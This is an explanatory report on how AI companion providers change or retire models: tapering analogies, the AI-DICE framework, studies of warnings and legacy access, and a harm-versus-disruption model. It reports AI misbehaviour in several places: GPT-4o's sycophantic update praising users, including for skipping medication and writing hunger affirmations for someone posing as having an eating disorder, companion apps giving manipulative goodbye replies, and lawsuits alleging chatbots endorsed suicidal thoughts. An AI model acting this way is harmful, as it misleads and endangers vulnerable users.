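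Nobody in the trial moved from one setting to another, so it can't show how people react when a warm chatbot becomes more distant. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the distant ones. Encouragingly, the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session, partly because people had grown to like the distant versions more. But those people had never used a warmer version of the same chatbot, as Ruth has.

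The same control also changed the model's sycophancy, its tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The model's average score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at a setting of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. Smokers can give up cigarettes and keep the nicotine for a while, but this control couldn't reduce sycophancy without also reducing warmth. A provider would need separate controls for the two, which the researchers did not try to build.

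Some changes have no equivalent of a dose, since a provider can't delete 30% of a character. It can gradually reduce the time people spend with the character, as Character.AI did for teenagers, but a ten-minute cut that barely affects the relationship at sixty minutes a day ends it at ten. The last step of an antidepressant taper also has a larger effect than an equal cut earlier on. Patients can reduce that effect by tapering to a very low dose before stopping, but cutting use to one minute a day first would hardly reduce the effect of losing a character.

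### One patient and millions of users

If Walter, the invented 82-year-old on lorazepam, can't sleep after a reduction, his doctor can raise the dose again for him alone. An AI provider usually updates everyone. If 10 million people use an AI companion and one in a thousand reacts badly, 10,000 people need help in the same week, and the company may not know who they are.

Updating everyone in the same way is partly a choice. Luka and OpenAI both gave the old version back to some users and not others, so a provider can run different versions for different users. However, a provider does not know its users as a doctor knows a patient. It could search conversations for signs that someone is at risk, but this would mean analysing people's most private messages, and software would misread some of them.

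A provider can also try an update on a small random group of users first, compare them with everyone else and learn within days whether the update tends to cause distress. Walter's doctor could not learn that from one patient. Monitoring and reversibility can therefore work for AI systems if the provider prepares them before the change. Individual judgement is much harder to reproduce, and the nearest substitute may be to let users pick their own date for the change within a fixed period.

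### Duty and profit

Walter's doctor has a duty to put his health first, and normally earns nothing extra if he stays on lorazepam. An AI provider is more like a doctor who also makes the pills and sells them by subscription. It has a financial motive to keep users dependent, and another to drop a model that is expensive to run. It can present acting on either motive as care. For example, it could offer a lonely user a "gentle transition" that keeps them paying for another three months, or describe a cost cut as a safety measure.

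The way companies train models may also encourage dependence, even if nobody intends it. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically rely on people's preferences after a single interaction, which is when a relationship-seeking chatbot is most appealing. They tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had risen by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. Relationship-seeking did not measurably improve their participants' emotional or social health.

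Medicine has conflicts of interest too, and some of the harm from rapid opioid tapers came from insurers and pharmacies that applied a limit without knowing the patient. But a patient can usually assume that a taper is meant to help them. A chatbot user has less reason to assume this about a change to the system, so a provider that wants to be trusted like a doctor should be able to show who benefits from the pace it has chosen.

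### Four other models

Changing an AI system's behaviour may be more like other kinds of ending than like stopping a drug. Each comparison implies a different view of what harms the user, and so of what the provider should do.

| Model | What harms the user most | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a drug | Having to adapt too fast | Small steps, and a way back |
| Ending psychotherapy | An ending they had no part in | Planning the end together and practising skills |
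| Bereavement | Not knowing whether the companion is gone | A clear, final ending and time to mourn |
| Product recall | Continued exposure to a danger | Speed |
| Abandoned implant | Losing an ability | Continued support or a working replacement |

Psychotherapists often plan the end of treatment from the start. *Termination of psychotherapy* (Rabinowitz, Yim and Muran, 2025), a review of 67 studies of how therapy with adults ends, describes how cognitive behavioural therapists discuss the end in the first sessions and later space the meetings out, from every two weeks to monthly, then quarterly, then twice a year. Patients tend to be more satisfied and do better when they and the therapist agree to finish, though patients who are doing well are probably also more willing to finish. A slower ending isn't always better, since in one of the studies 37% of treatments ended too early and 23%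 too late, and satisfaction was lower in both groups.

Updating an AI system differs from ending therapy because a therapist normally ends treatment when the patient is ready, whereas companies release updates whether or not users are ready. A closer comparison is a therapist who changes jobs and transfers patients to a colleague. OpenAI did something similar when it continued GPT-4o conversations on GPT-5. Unlike a new therapist, though, GPT-5 replaced its predecessor under the same product name, in the same app and partway through existing conversations.

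The comparison with bereavement suggests that users need to know the companion is gone. Poonsiriwong and colleagues base their advice on the dual process model of grief, in which people recover by alternating between facing the loss and getting on with life. They prefer it to the five stages of grief, which assume steady progress towards acceptance. They also note that people around a user may dismiss the loss as silly, which can make it harder to mourn.

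This model's weakness is that a company can often bring the companion back, whereas a dead relative can't return. GPT-4o's users could reasonably think that OpenAI still had it on a server, and OpenAI had already restored it once under pressure from them. After that reversal, users may not believe an announcement that the next removal is final.

A product recall treats the old version as a hazard, like a heater that catches fire. The aim is to get people to stop using it quickly, and an AI provider can do this almost perfectly because it controls the servers. Recall seems to fit many of the disruptions that Do and colleagues catalogued. Safety or legal compliance was a reason for all five restrictions on what users could talk about, and for five of the 11 withdrawals. But a recall works best when people can easily do without the product or replace it. When a manufacturer recalls a pacemaker,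 doctors may leave it in place and monitor it, because removing it can be riskier than the fault.

Implants also show what can happen when a company stops supporting something that people depend on. Second Sight's Argus II, a retinal implant with 60 electrodes, gave some blind people crude black-and-white vision. According to *Brain-computer interface commercialization*, one patient could see the stripes of a crosswalk again. After years of financial trouble, the company began to phase out the implant in 2019 and paused technical support in 2020, which left some users blind again. *An update on visual prosthesis* notes that people who still have the implant can get very little repair if it fails.

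These people needed spare parts and technicians. Gradually dimming the picture or saying farewell would not have helped them. *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* gives a definition of abandonment that Michael Okun's research group developed for devices that stimulate the nervous system. Under this definition, abandonment includes failing to provide the fundamentals of consent, to give reasonable medical, technical or financial support before the end of the device's labelled lifetime, or to address urgent safety needs.

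Implants are probably the best model for practical dependence, for example when a person with limited mobility runs their home through a voice assistant. But a chatbot has no labelled lifetime, and replacing it doesn't take surgery. People who work on implants also disagree about their duties. In *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants*, one developer recalled the shock and loss of a paralysed person who had to give up a brain-controlled exoskeleton when a trial ended. Another considered ending support a grey area, because participants consent after hearing many times that they may not benefit.

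### The AI-DICE framework

Kelly (2026) combines ideas from therapy, grief and tapering in *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*. These effects are the psychological and behavioural responses, such as distress, grief or anxiety, that arise when an AI-driven mental health intervention suddenly ends or gets worse. Kelly distinguishes them from addiction and ordinary withdrawal because they come from losing what felt like a therapeutic or supportive relationship, particularly if the user thought of the AI as humanlike. The framework is mainly about mental health tools, but Kelly notes that many people already use commercial chatbots for the same purpose.

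Kelly sorts endings by whether the provider planned them and whether it told users beforehand. Cases from 2023 to 2026 fit all four combinations:

| | Users had warning | Users had no warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Planned** | Guided offboarding: GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026 | Silent discontinuation: GPT-4o's removal in August 2025 |
| **Unplanned** | Emergency offboarding: the closure of Embodied, Moxie's maker | Abrupt loss: Replika's removal of erotic role-play |

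GPT-4o's retirement barely fits Kelly's category of guided offboarding, because Kelly expects providers to prepare users as well as notify them. The most useful category is silent discontinuation, in which Kelly includes safety patches that change a system's behaviour without warning. A provider may have worked on the patch for months, but for users the change is as sudden as the provider's bankruptcy would be.

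Any of the four can involve a complete loss of access or what Kelly calls functional degradation, in which the system stays available but its personality or responsiveness changes substantially. Kelly nicknames the result "zombie AI". Ruth's update would count as functional degradation, but the term is misleading because the update was partly an improvement. Her assistant became worse at comforting her, but it also stopped praising her for skipping her tablets.

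Kelly proposes that, before users become attached, the provider should tell them at sign-up that the service may end and how, and ask them to agree to a plan for ending it. During use, the AI should "scaffold then fade", giving a lot of structured help at first and then handing more over to the user, who practises coping skills from established therapies. Before a planned ending, the provider should send repeated countdown reminders and reduce the AI's involvement, ideally at a pace the user can control.

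If there is no time for this, Kelly recommends a short closing message that explains the reason, treats distress as normal, reviews what the user has achieved and suggests other sources of help. Users should also be able to export their conversations and a personal coping plan. People at high risk, such as those with suicidal thoughts, should get a longer taper where possible, an earlier referral and human support. Since many people use these tools because they can't get a therapist, the basic protections have to work automatically. Kelly says that keeping some form of access may be better than even the best-planned ending.

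These suggestions are sensible, but the article is a viewpoint, not a trial. Kelly says the model still needs validation and found no questionnaire designed to measure the harm it describes. Some of the advice could also backfire. Kelly acknowledges that reminding people their AI is temporary might weaken the bond that makes it useful. However, fewer people drop out of therapies with a fixed length. "Scaffold then fade" also assumes that the user is getting better, which a provider can't assume about everyone who receives a safety update.

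### A gradual fade or a definite end

Changing a companion's personality gradually, as a drug is tapered, conflicts with giving users a clear ending to grieve. If Ruth's provider made her assistant slightly less warm every week for ten weeks, each step might be too small to upset her, but she couldn't name a day when the old assistant had gone. Some users facing that kind of uncertainty kept trying to repair their companions. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend explicit endings but also want companies to phase out features and replace models gradually.

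People could spend less and less time with the companion and then say goodbye on a date that everyone knows, as long as the companion itself stays the same. Tapering and saying goodbye are hard to combine only when the taper changes the companion's character.

Another reason to keep a companion warm until the end is that a fade ending in coldness could spoil the farewell. When a trial by Kirk and colleagues finished, participants could say goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, about 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5% for the other versions. The people in the coldest group had talked to a cold chatbot all month, though, so the result may not apply to one that had cooled gradually.

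Neither Kirk and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues compared a gradual change with an abrupt one, but researchers could adapt their methods to do so. Volunteers would talk to a warm chatbot for several months, knowing that it would eventually change. For a randomly chosen half, the chatbot would stay warm until an announced last day. For the others, it would become less warm in steps over the eight weeks before that day. Everyone would then use the same cool version, and the researchers would follow them for three months.

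If people need time to adapt, the group whose chatbot changes abruptly should be agitated and sleep poorly for the first few days, and the gradual group should suffer less in total. If grief matters more, the gradual group should spend longer trying to get the old chatbot back and be no better off after three months.

A chatbot study could also separate the effect of the change from the effect of learning about it, as researchers did when they secretly replaced antidepressants with placebos. If participants consented to a change at an unknown time, the chatbot could be made colder without telling them when. Distress that began with the colder replies, even in people who hadn't noticed a change, would suggest something like withdrawal. Distress that began only when people noticed or heard about the change would look more like grief.

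Finally, researchers could offer distressed participants an equally warm chatbot with a new name and no shared history. Participants whose distress eased had probably missed the warmth, while those who rejected the new chatbot had probably missed that particular companion. The test for Ruth's emails is simpler. If another assistant drafts them just as well, she needs a replacement at work that is ready on the day of the change.

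## How can a change be made gradually, and does that help?

A provider can soften a change by warning users, keeping the old version available for a while, reducing use in steps or helping people move elsewhere. Warning users and letting them return to the old version both seem to help, but the experimental evidence for warnings comes from 26 people, and the evidence for letting users return comes from an imagined scenario. It is unclear whether making the change gradually also helps, because no study seems to have compared gradual and abrupt changes to an AI companion.

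### Telling users in advance

A provider can give notice with very little effort by explaining in the app what will change, when and why. Users can then save conversations, find another tool for work or say goodbye, as Soulmate's users did in their last week with the app.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *No Time to Say Goodbye*, tested whether a warning reduces the sense of loss when an AI companion ends. Twenty-six people talked to a companion, which ended suddenly for some and after a warning for the others. Those who were warned felt less loss, and the difference was clearest for sadness. The effect was large, with the warning accounting for about a quarter of the variation in people's sense of loss that the rest of the analysis did not explain.

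The warning helped most among people who felt something like a personal bond with the companion. It lowered their sense of loss by 1.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.81 among the others. But if the groups were of similar size, each of these comparisons involved about 13 people, and a couple of unusually sad participants could have changed the result a lot. Participants had also only just met the companion, so their loss can't have been much like what Ruth, the invented widow, would feel if she lost an assistant she had talked to every evening for a year. Kim and colleagues found no commercial drawback to the warning, but an experiment this small can't show whether paying subscribers would cancel.

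The Reddit comparison of 19 disruptions found no immediate benefit from advance notice. However, Do and colleagues gave each disruption a single start date and did not model the announcement separately, so their method can't show whether a warning reduces distress or only causes some of it earlier.

A warning is also much less useful if it is vague or late. Users of the companion app Chai discovered some new limits only when they ran into them, and the explanation came later, on Reddit. Character.AI did better when it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it said that the platform was still running but would close if it could not find a buyer, and it linked to support resources. This was honest, but users could not tell whether to say goodbye. A provider that doesn't yet know what will happen can at least tell users when it expects to know.

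### A way back to the old version

Legacy access means the old version stays available for a time or for some users. It costs more than giving users notice because the provider has to run two models and fix urgent faults in both. People who keep using the old version also remain exposed to whatever was wrong with it.

In their fourth study, De Freitas and colleagues tested whether users of AI companions mourn less after an update if they can return to the original companion. They asked 320 users to imagine an update. For some, the companion stayed the same. For others, it acted cold and uninterested in deep conversation, and rejected their attempts to spend time with it. Some people in each group also read that the company let users return to the original companion.

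| Imagined update | Mourning with no way back | Mourning with a way back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion stays the same | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

The option to go back reduced mourning for a cold companion by almost 12 points. But people in that group still mourned more than twice as much as those who had the same option and an unchanged companion. They also scored 70, against 23, on a measure of feeling that the companion was no longer the same individual. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that it is still best to avoid changes that make a companion seem like someone else.

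Offering people a way back to the earlier version nearly doubled mourning when nothing had changed, though from a very low level. The researchers suggest that the offer made people suspect a hidden difference between the versions. A provider probably shouldn't attach an "undo" button to every routine update, since it could worry people about changes they would never have noticed.

How the option works is less certain. It seemed to make people less likely to feel that their companion was gone, whereas the researchers had expected it to comfort people who already felt that way. They reached this explanation after looking at the data, so it needs a new test. Participants were also predicting their feelings about an imaginary update, and 77% of them had no paid subscription.

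The result seems to conflict with what Poonsiriwong and colleagues found on Reddit, where people who thought a loss was reversible often kept trying to undo it. But those people usually had only workarounds that kept failing, while the participants in the experiment imagined a company that let them return. Being able to go back may comfort people, even if only hoping to go back keeps them from moving on.

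In the experiment, the option to go back also had no end date, whereas legacy access usually does. A few extra weeks of access might give users time to prepare, or might only lead to a second loss. GPT-4o users lost the model in August 2025, got it back within days if they paid, and lost it again in February 2026. Temporary access still seems worth offering, but the provider should announce the end date at the start and keep to it.

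### Letting users choose the day

In an opt-in period, the provider offers the new version alongside the old one, and users switch when they are ready. On a fixed date, the provider moves everyone who hasn't switched. This gives users some control over when they stop using the old version. Such control seemed to help people who ended a relationship with an AI themselves, though they may simply have been ready to leave.

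The people who wait longest to switch will probably be the most attached, and may also be those the old behaviour harms most. Ruth would have little reason to give up an assistant that takes her side about her sister and praises her for skipping her blood-pressure tablets. The provider could reduce this harm by correcting the advice about medicines in both versions immediately and making only the rest of the change optional.

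An opt-in period can also mislead the provider, because the users least attached to the old version switch first. Even if the first million switch without complaint, the last hundred thousand may still object. To predict how everyone will react, the provider also needs to try the new version on a random group of users.

### Falling time limits at Character.AI

Character.AI has come closest so far to a real taper. On October 29, 2025, the company announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chat by November 25. According to Fortune (2025), it would first limit them to two hours of chat a day and then lower the limit. It also said it was building other ways for teenagers to use the characters, such as making videos and stories.

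The company presented the slow pace as a precaution. A spokesperson told KQED that the company had consulted experts in teenagers' online safety (*AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*). But 27 days would not count as slow in the analysis of antidepressant trials, where a slow taper had to last more than four weeks.

The limits also affected users very differently. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) mentions reports of teenagers using Character.AI for as long as seven hours a day. A teenager who used it that much lost five hours on the first day, more than they lost at the end. A teenager who chatted for half an hour a day was unaffected until the limit fell below 30 minutes, and may then have gone from normal use to none within days. The company knew how long each person spent on the app, so it could have cut their usual time by a percentage instead.

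Some people feared the ban would be dangerous even with these steps. KQED reported that a bioethics professor at UC Berkeley warned of self-harm and suicide among children who lost their chatbots, and asked the state to issue a public service announcement. It also described a 14-year-old boy in Florida who became despondent after his mother took away his phone, and with it the chatbot he had fallen in love with. He later died, and his mother came to understand his despondency as a mixture of withdrawal and grief. One family's experience can't establish what caused a death, but it is a good reason to watch children closely after they lose a chatbot.

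Later reports show that the ban upset some teenagers. Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, quotes one who wrote on Reddit, "I cried over it for days." Australia's eSafety Commissioner notes that teenagers kept some other features. These included making videos of characters, which is a poor substitute for talking to them.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that software had classified as likely to be from teenagers. Some users supported age limits but thought a total ban went too far. They wanted the platform to block sexual content but still allow comfort and creative writing. One had used an app to cope with mental health problems and could no longer do so because of their age. Users also emphasised that they needed time to adjust and something to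 turn to instead.

None of this shows whether the falling limits helped, because there was no similar group of teenagers who lost open-ended chat overnight. The people who posted may also have been the most upset, and some of the most attached may never have left. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* points out that signing up with a false age is easy and that young people reportedly still get in. Character.AI could learn more from its own records, for example by checking whether teenagers who were already using the app less before the deadline made fewer attempts to return.

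### Changing the personality by degrees

A provider can let users adjust an AI system's personality, as OpenAI does with its settings for warmth and enthusiasm. This takes little extra work once the settings exist. But users may not recognise a companion by its warmth. In the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied, one user wanted a character back with its familiar wording, emojis and excited punctuation. A provider could preserve many of these habits through the system's standing instructions while changing what it says about medicines. Nobody seems to have tested whether this makes a safety update easier for users to accept.

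The provider could also adjust the personality itself, a little each week, without telling anyone. The best argument for doing this quietly is that a warning can itself cause distress. According to one review, perhaps half of the symptoms people report after stopping antidepressants come from expecting to feel bad. If Ruth didn't notice her assistant becoming less flattering, she wouldn't dread the change.

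People who care about a companion watch it closely. When Character.AI introduced a model called PipSqueak 2, users complained that characters had become repetitive and no longer matched their earlier personalities. If a change isn't announced, users who think something is different can't tell whether the change is deliberate, a fault or imagined. The experiment on reverting suggests that even a hint of a hidden change can make people mourn a companion that hasn't changed.

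Users also can't prepare for a change they haven't been told about. If Ruth's emails slowly get worse, she may blame her own dictation before she thinks of looking for another tool. The provider may receive fewer complaints only because users don't know what to complain about. Making a change gradually without announcing it therefore seems mostly to make it harder to notice, rather than kinder. A reasonable compromise is to announce the whole change and when it will start and finish, without sending a message about every step.

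### Changing less

A provider can also avoid some of the harm by leaving more of the system as it was. Machine-learning researchers have worked on this problem for years, mainly for software that gives right or wrong answers. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, proposed a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

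Suppose the old version is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and two possible replacements are each right in 850. The first gets 790 of the original 800 right, a compatibility of about 99%. The second gets only 700 of them right, a compatibility of 87.5%, but gets more of the other 200 cases right. The replacements are equally accurate, but the second makes 100 mistakes in cases where users had learned to trust the system, while the first makes 10.

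Bansal and colleagues showed that an update that makes an AI more accurate can still make a person and the AI perform worse together, if the AI makes new mistakes where the person doesn't expect them. They changed the training process to penalise such mistakes more heavily. A larger penalty makes the update more compatible with what users expect but can leave it less accurate overall, so the developer must decide how much accuracy to give up.

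Later researchers call these new mistakes negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) reduced them in image recognition by training the new model to stay close to the old one, particularly on examples the old one had got right. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) took a similar approach with language models, training a small add-on that reduced negative flips by up to 40%, for example when moving from Llama 1 to Llama 2.

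These methods work better for Ruth's emails than for her evening conversations. A provider could collect typical office tasks, check that the new version still does them well and fix what it gets wrong before release. The conversations are harder to check because there is no single right reply to someone who misses her husband, and because a safety update is supposed to change some replies. But the provider could still separate the conversations it wants to change, such as those about skipping tablets, and have people judge whether replies in the rest are as good as before.

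Controlling one trait at a time would also help. The steering vector that Kirk and colleagues used changed warmth and flattery together. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find a separate vector for a trait such as sycophancy, using software that compares a model's internal activity when it displays the trait with its activity when it avoids it. Developers can then check, before training, whether a set of examples is likely to make the model more sycophantic.

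Developers can also add the sycophancy vector temporarily during training, so that the model doesn't have to become more sycophantic to fit the examples. When they remove the vector afterwards, the model is less sycophantic than it would have been without this step. Chen and colleagues tested this on fairly small open models. It has not been shown to make an updated companion feel the same to someone who loved the old one.

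### Taking the companion elsewhere

Export lets users download their conversations, and sometimes a character's description and memories. Inflection, for example, let users of its chatbot Pi export their conversations when it shifted its focus to business customers. Migration recreates the companion on another service. Only eight of the 30 disruptions that Do and colleagues catalogued came with any practical support, such as export, legacy access or a refund. In their Reddit data, loneliness rose more after changes without such support.

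An export tool takes fairly little work to build, but the file may contain someone's most private thoughts and end up on a shared laptop. When Chai limited the visible history to 14 days, users objected partly because they liked to return to old conversations and continue them. An exported file lets users reread a conversation, but if they continue it elsewhere, a different model will answer.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend letting users export their records in open, readable formats, because the records can help people make sense of what the relationship meant. But an archive can also lead someone to keep trying to repair a companion, like the user who loaded old conversations again and again. Providers should probably offer export anyway. Someone who wants to move their work needs it, and people desperate to recreate a companion will copy the conversations by hand without it. For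 Ruth's job, a few good emails and the instructions that produced them would be more useful than a year of chat history.

### Saying goodbye

A planned farewell gives users a last conversation on a date they know in advance. The companion acknowledges that it is ending and perhaps looks back on what they talked about. This costs the company little, but a company that profits when people keep chatting has a reason to do it badly. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* found that more than a third of replies to a user's goodbye on leading companion apps were manipulative, for example by pressing the user to respond. In experiments, these replies kept people talking out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment.

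Even a sincere farewell could make someone feel guilty. One user whose post Namvarpour and colleagues studied felt bad about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, although the user knew the chatbot wasn't real. A companion that sounds heartbroken on its last day might leave such a user feeling that they had abandoned it. It would be safer for the companion to speak warmly about the user and say little about any feelings of its own.

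Poonsiriwong and colleagues, who work at the MIT Media Lab, propose four principles for endings:

1. **Closure:** make it clear that the relationship is ending, and let users end it themselves.
2. **Restoration:** give people room to mourn and also help them get on with their lives.
3. **Practice:** present role-play as a clearly marked rehearsal for dealing with people.
4. **Relatedness:** direct users towards human relationships.

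They illustrate these with mock-ups of an app whose companion is a cloud, chosen because clouds naturally form and disappear. When a user has made progress, such as contacting a friend despite social anxiety, the app suggests it may be time to finish. The cloud says, "the things you practiced here—they leave with you, not with me." Later screens list what the user has achieved and help them write a message to a real person.

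Closure and restoration are useful for almost any change that ends a relationship. Practice and relatedness depend more on how the provider designed the companion from the start, and the final week is rather late to introduce them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues have not tested the designs on users. They also acknowledge that some people turn to AI because they have no accepting person to talk to. A suggestion to message a friend could hurt someone who has none. The mock-ups also include a ceremony that describes the companion as meaningful but not real, which some grieving users might find dismissive.

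They advise companies to assess, before an update, how users are likely to understand it, including whether it will seem final. Companies should also be able to run the old and new models side by side, and should let a companion mention the coming change in conversation. This would give people like Ruth a chance to ask about it.

### An eight-week plan

The following plan is an illustration, and no study has tested it. It assumes that Ruth's provider has already tried the new version on a small random group, and that the old version, with its advice about medicines corrected, is safe enough to keep for eight weeks.

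| Week | What the provider does | What Ruth might do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Corrects advice about medicines in both versions. Announces what else will change, why, and the closing date. Opens export. | Saves the conversations and emails she wants to keep. |
| 2 | Offers the new version beside the old one and labels each clearly. | Tries the new version on a few emails. |
| 3–4 | Compares how the versions handle common tasks and fixes new mistakes. | Moves her office work across and keeps the old version for the evenings. |
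| 5–6 | Makes the new version the default, with the old one still available. Offers contact with a trained person to anyone who is struggling. | Talks to the new version on some evenings and tells her doctor if she is sleeping badly. |
| 7 | Sends a reminder and offers an optional farewell. | Says goodbye, or decides not to. |
| 8 | Closes the old version on the announced date. | Uses the new version or something else. |
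| Next three months | Watches for lasting distress and keeps fixing faults. | Reports problems and gets help if she needs it. |

In this plan, the old version stays as warm as before until its last day, because making its replies colder each week could spoil the farewell without making the loss easier. The plan also has no daily time limit, since Ruth can reduce her own use and her emails shouldn't stop halfway through a working day.

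Eight weeks is a guess. It is about twice the warning OpenAI gave for GPT-5.5, and it gives users time to try the new version at work before they depend on it. But it is also almost a third of the time GPT-5.5 was available in ChatGPT, so a provider that allowed eight weeks for every model would spend much of the year running two. The provider might keep the full plan for changes that end or greatly alter a relationship, and give shorter notice of ordinary updates.

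The provider should delay the closing date if the new version turns out to have a serious fault, but not just because some people are still using the old version on the last evening. If it delays once for that reason, users will reasonably expect another delay, and fewer will prepare next time.

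## When should a harmful behaviour be removed at once?

The eight-week plan is suitable only if the old version is safe enough to keep running for that long. If a chatbot encourages people to starve themselves or stop taking vital medicines, every week of a gradual change exposes more people to advice the provider already knows is dangerous.

The number of users makes this argument much stronger. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Suppose a behaviour seriously harms one user in ten million each week. Testers would almost certainly miss a harm that rare, but it would still affect 50 people a week, or 400 over eight weeks. Some of the harm would also be permanent. Someone who loses a beloved companion may be miserable for months and then recover, but a death caused by bad advice can't be reversed. A behaviour that poses this kind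 of risk should therefore be removed at once rather than phased out.

The main argument against removing a harmful behaviour at once is that an abrupt change can also endanger people. Do and colleagues found that suicidal expression on Reddit probably rises after an average disruption. A provider may therefore have to compare two risks to life without knowing the size of either.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew within days

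The clearest case for removing a behaviour at once is an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI released the update over April 24 and 25, 2025 (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The new version praised users too much, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, and it wrote them.

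By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The full reversal took about 24 hours because the company didn't want to cause new faults by rushing.

OpenAI had little reason to go more slowly. Users had had the new behaviour for only a few days, so few could have come to depend on it. The company could also go back to a version that hundreds of millions of people had been using the week before. A provider that removes a behaviour after a year has neither advantage.

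The episode also shows how a provider can miss a harmful behaviour. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One of them rewarded the model in training for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people tend to like replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

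A trial on a small group can therefore favour the more harmful version if it measures only what people like. A provider testing a safety update this way also needs to look for bad advice and signs of distress. OpenAI promised to treat personality and behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also promised to announce even subtle updates.

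### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

The rollback restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI considered more balanced. But many people have since sued the company, alleging that GPT-4o harmed them or their relatives. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, and that OpenAI released it without adequate safety testing. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the coordinated cases arise from GPT-4o.

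The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide. The Decoder reports that his family accuses OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI expressed sympathy but said that the complaint quoted Adam's chats selectively, and that it had given the court the full transcripts under seal. OpenAI was blunter in its legal filing, where it blamed "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" on Adam's side, according to LexisNexis, which cites NBC's reporting.

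By December 1, 2026, the coordinated group of lawsuits against OpenAI before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco had grown to 33 (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI calls it a service, which would protect the company from the stricter rules of product liability. A federal court in Florida treated Character.AI's chatbot as a product and allowed a similar claim to proceed, but that ruling doesn't bind a California court. Separately, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14 (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

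The plaintiffs still have to prove these allegations. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asks people to reserve judgment because early filings often leave out important circumstances. That is reasonable advice for deciding who is to blame. But a provider can't wait for a verdict before making its system safer, because a court may take years and people use the system every day.

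One of the newer cases suggests that, if the allegations are true, replacing GPT-4o was not enough to remove the danger. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His father alleges in the lawsuit that Mathias began expressing suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March, more than a month after GPT-4o was retired, so a newer model presumably wrote the replies.

### Comparing the danger with the disruption

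A simple model can help a provider choose between a fast change and a slow one. The numbers are invented. Suppose a behaviour causes H serious harms a week, such as suicide attempts or medical emergencies. Removing it overnight causes 10 equally serious crises among people who relied on it. Fading it out evenly over eight weeks causes only 5, but the behaviour continues at half its usual level on average, causing 8 × ½ × H = 4H further harms.

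cost of abrupt removal = 10

cost of an eight-week fade = 5 + 4H

The fade is better only if H, the number of serious harms a week, is below 1.25. At one a week, the total harm is 9 with the fade and 10 with abrupt removal. At two a week, the fade's total rises to 13. The table shows how the 1.25 threshold changes when one of the assumptions changes.

| Assumption | The fade is better if H is below |
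|---|---|
| Original numbers | 1.25 |
| The fade prevents 2 crises instead of 5 | 0.5 |
| The fade prevents no crises | Never better |
| Abrupt removal causes 30 crises and the fade 15 | 3.75 |
| The fade takes two weeks and still prevents 5 crises | 5 |
| The people at risk stay fully exposed until the last day | 0.63 |
| A crisis is half as bad as a harm from the old behaviour | 0.63 |

The least certain number is how many crises the fade prevents. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the fade may prevent none. If so, it would expose people to a known danger for eight weeks without any benefit. That is a good reason to remove a serious hazard quickly unless the provider has evidence that a slower change would protect people. The provider can still give a few days' warning of the rest of the change, because a short delay does much less harm than an eight-week one.

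Uncertainty about H often favours speed too, because a small chance of severe harm can matter more than the most likely outcome. Suppose a provider thinks H is probably 0.5 but sees a 10% chance that it is 20. The fade is better if H is 0.5, but the average is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.45, and at that value the fade does more damage overall (14.8) than abrupt removal (10).

However, the same reasoning applies to abrupt removal. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that abrupt removal would cause 100 crises instead of 10, and that the fade would still halve the number. The average harm is then almost the same, at 19 for abrupt removal and 19.3 for the fade. A provider will therefore move too fast if it considers only the worst case for the old behaviour, and too slowly if it considers only the worst case for the change.

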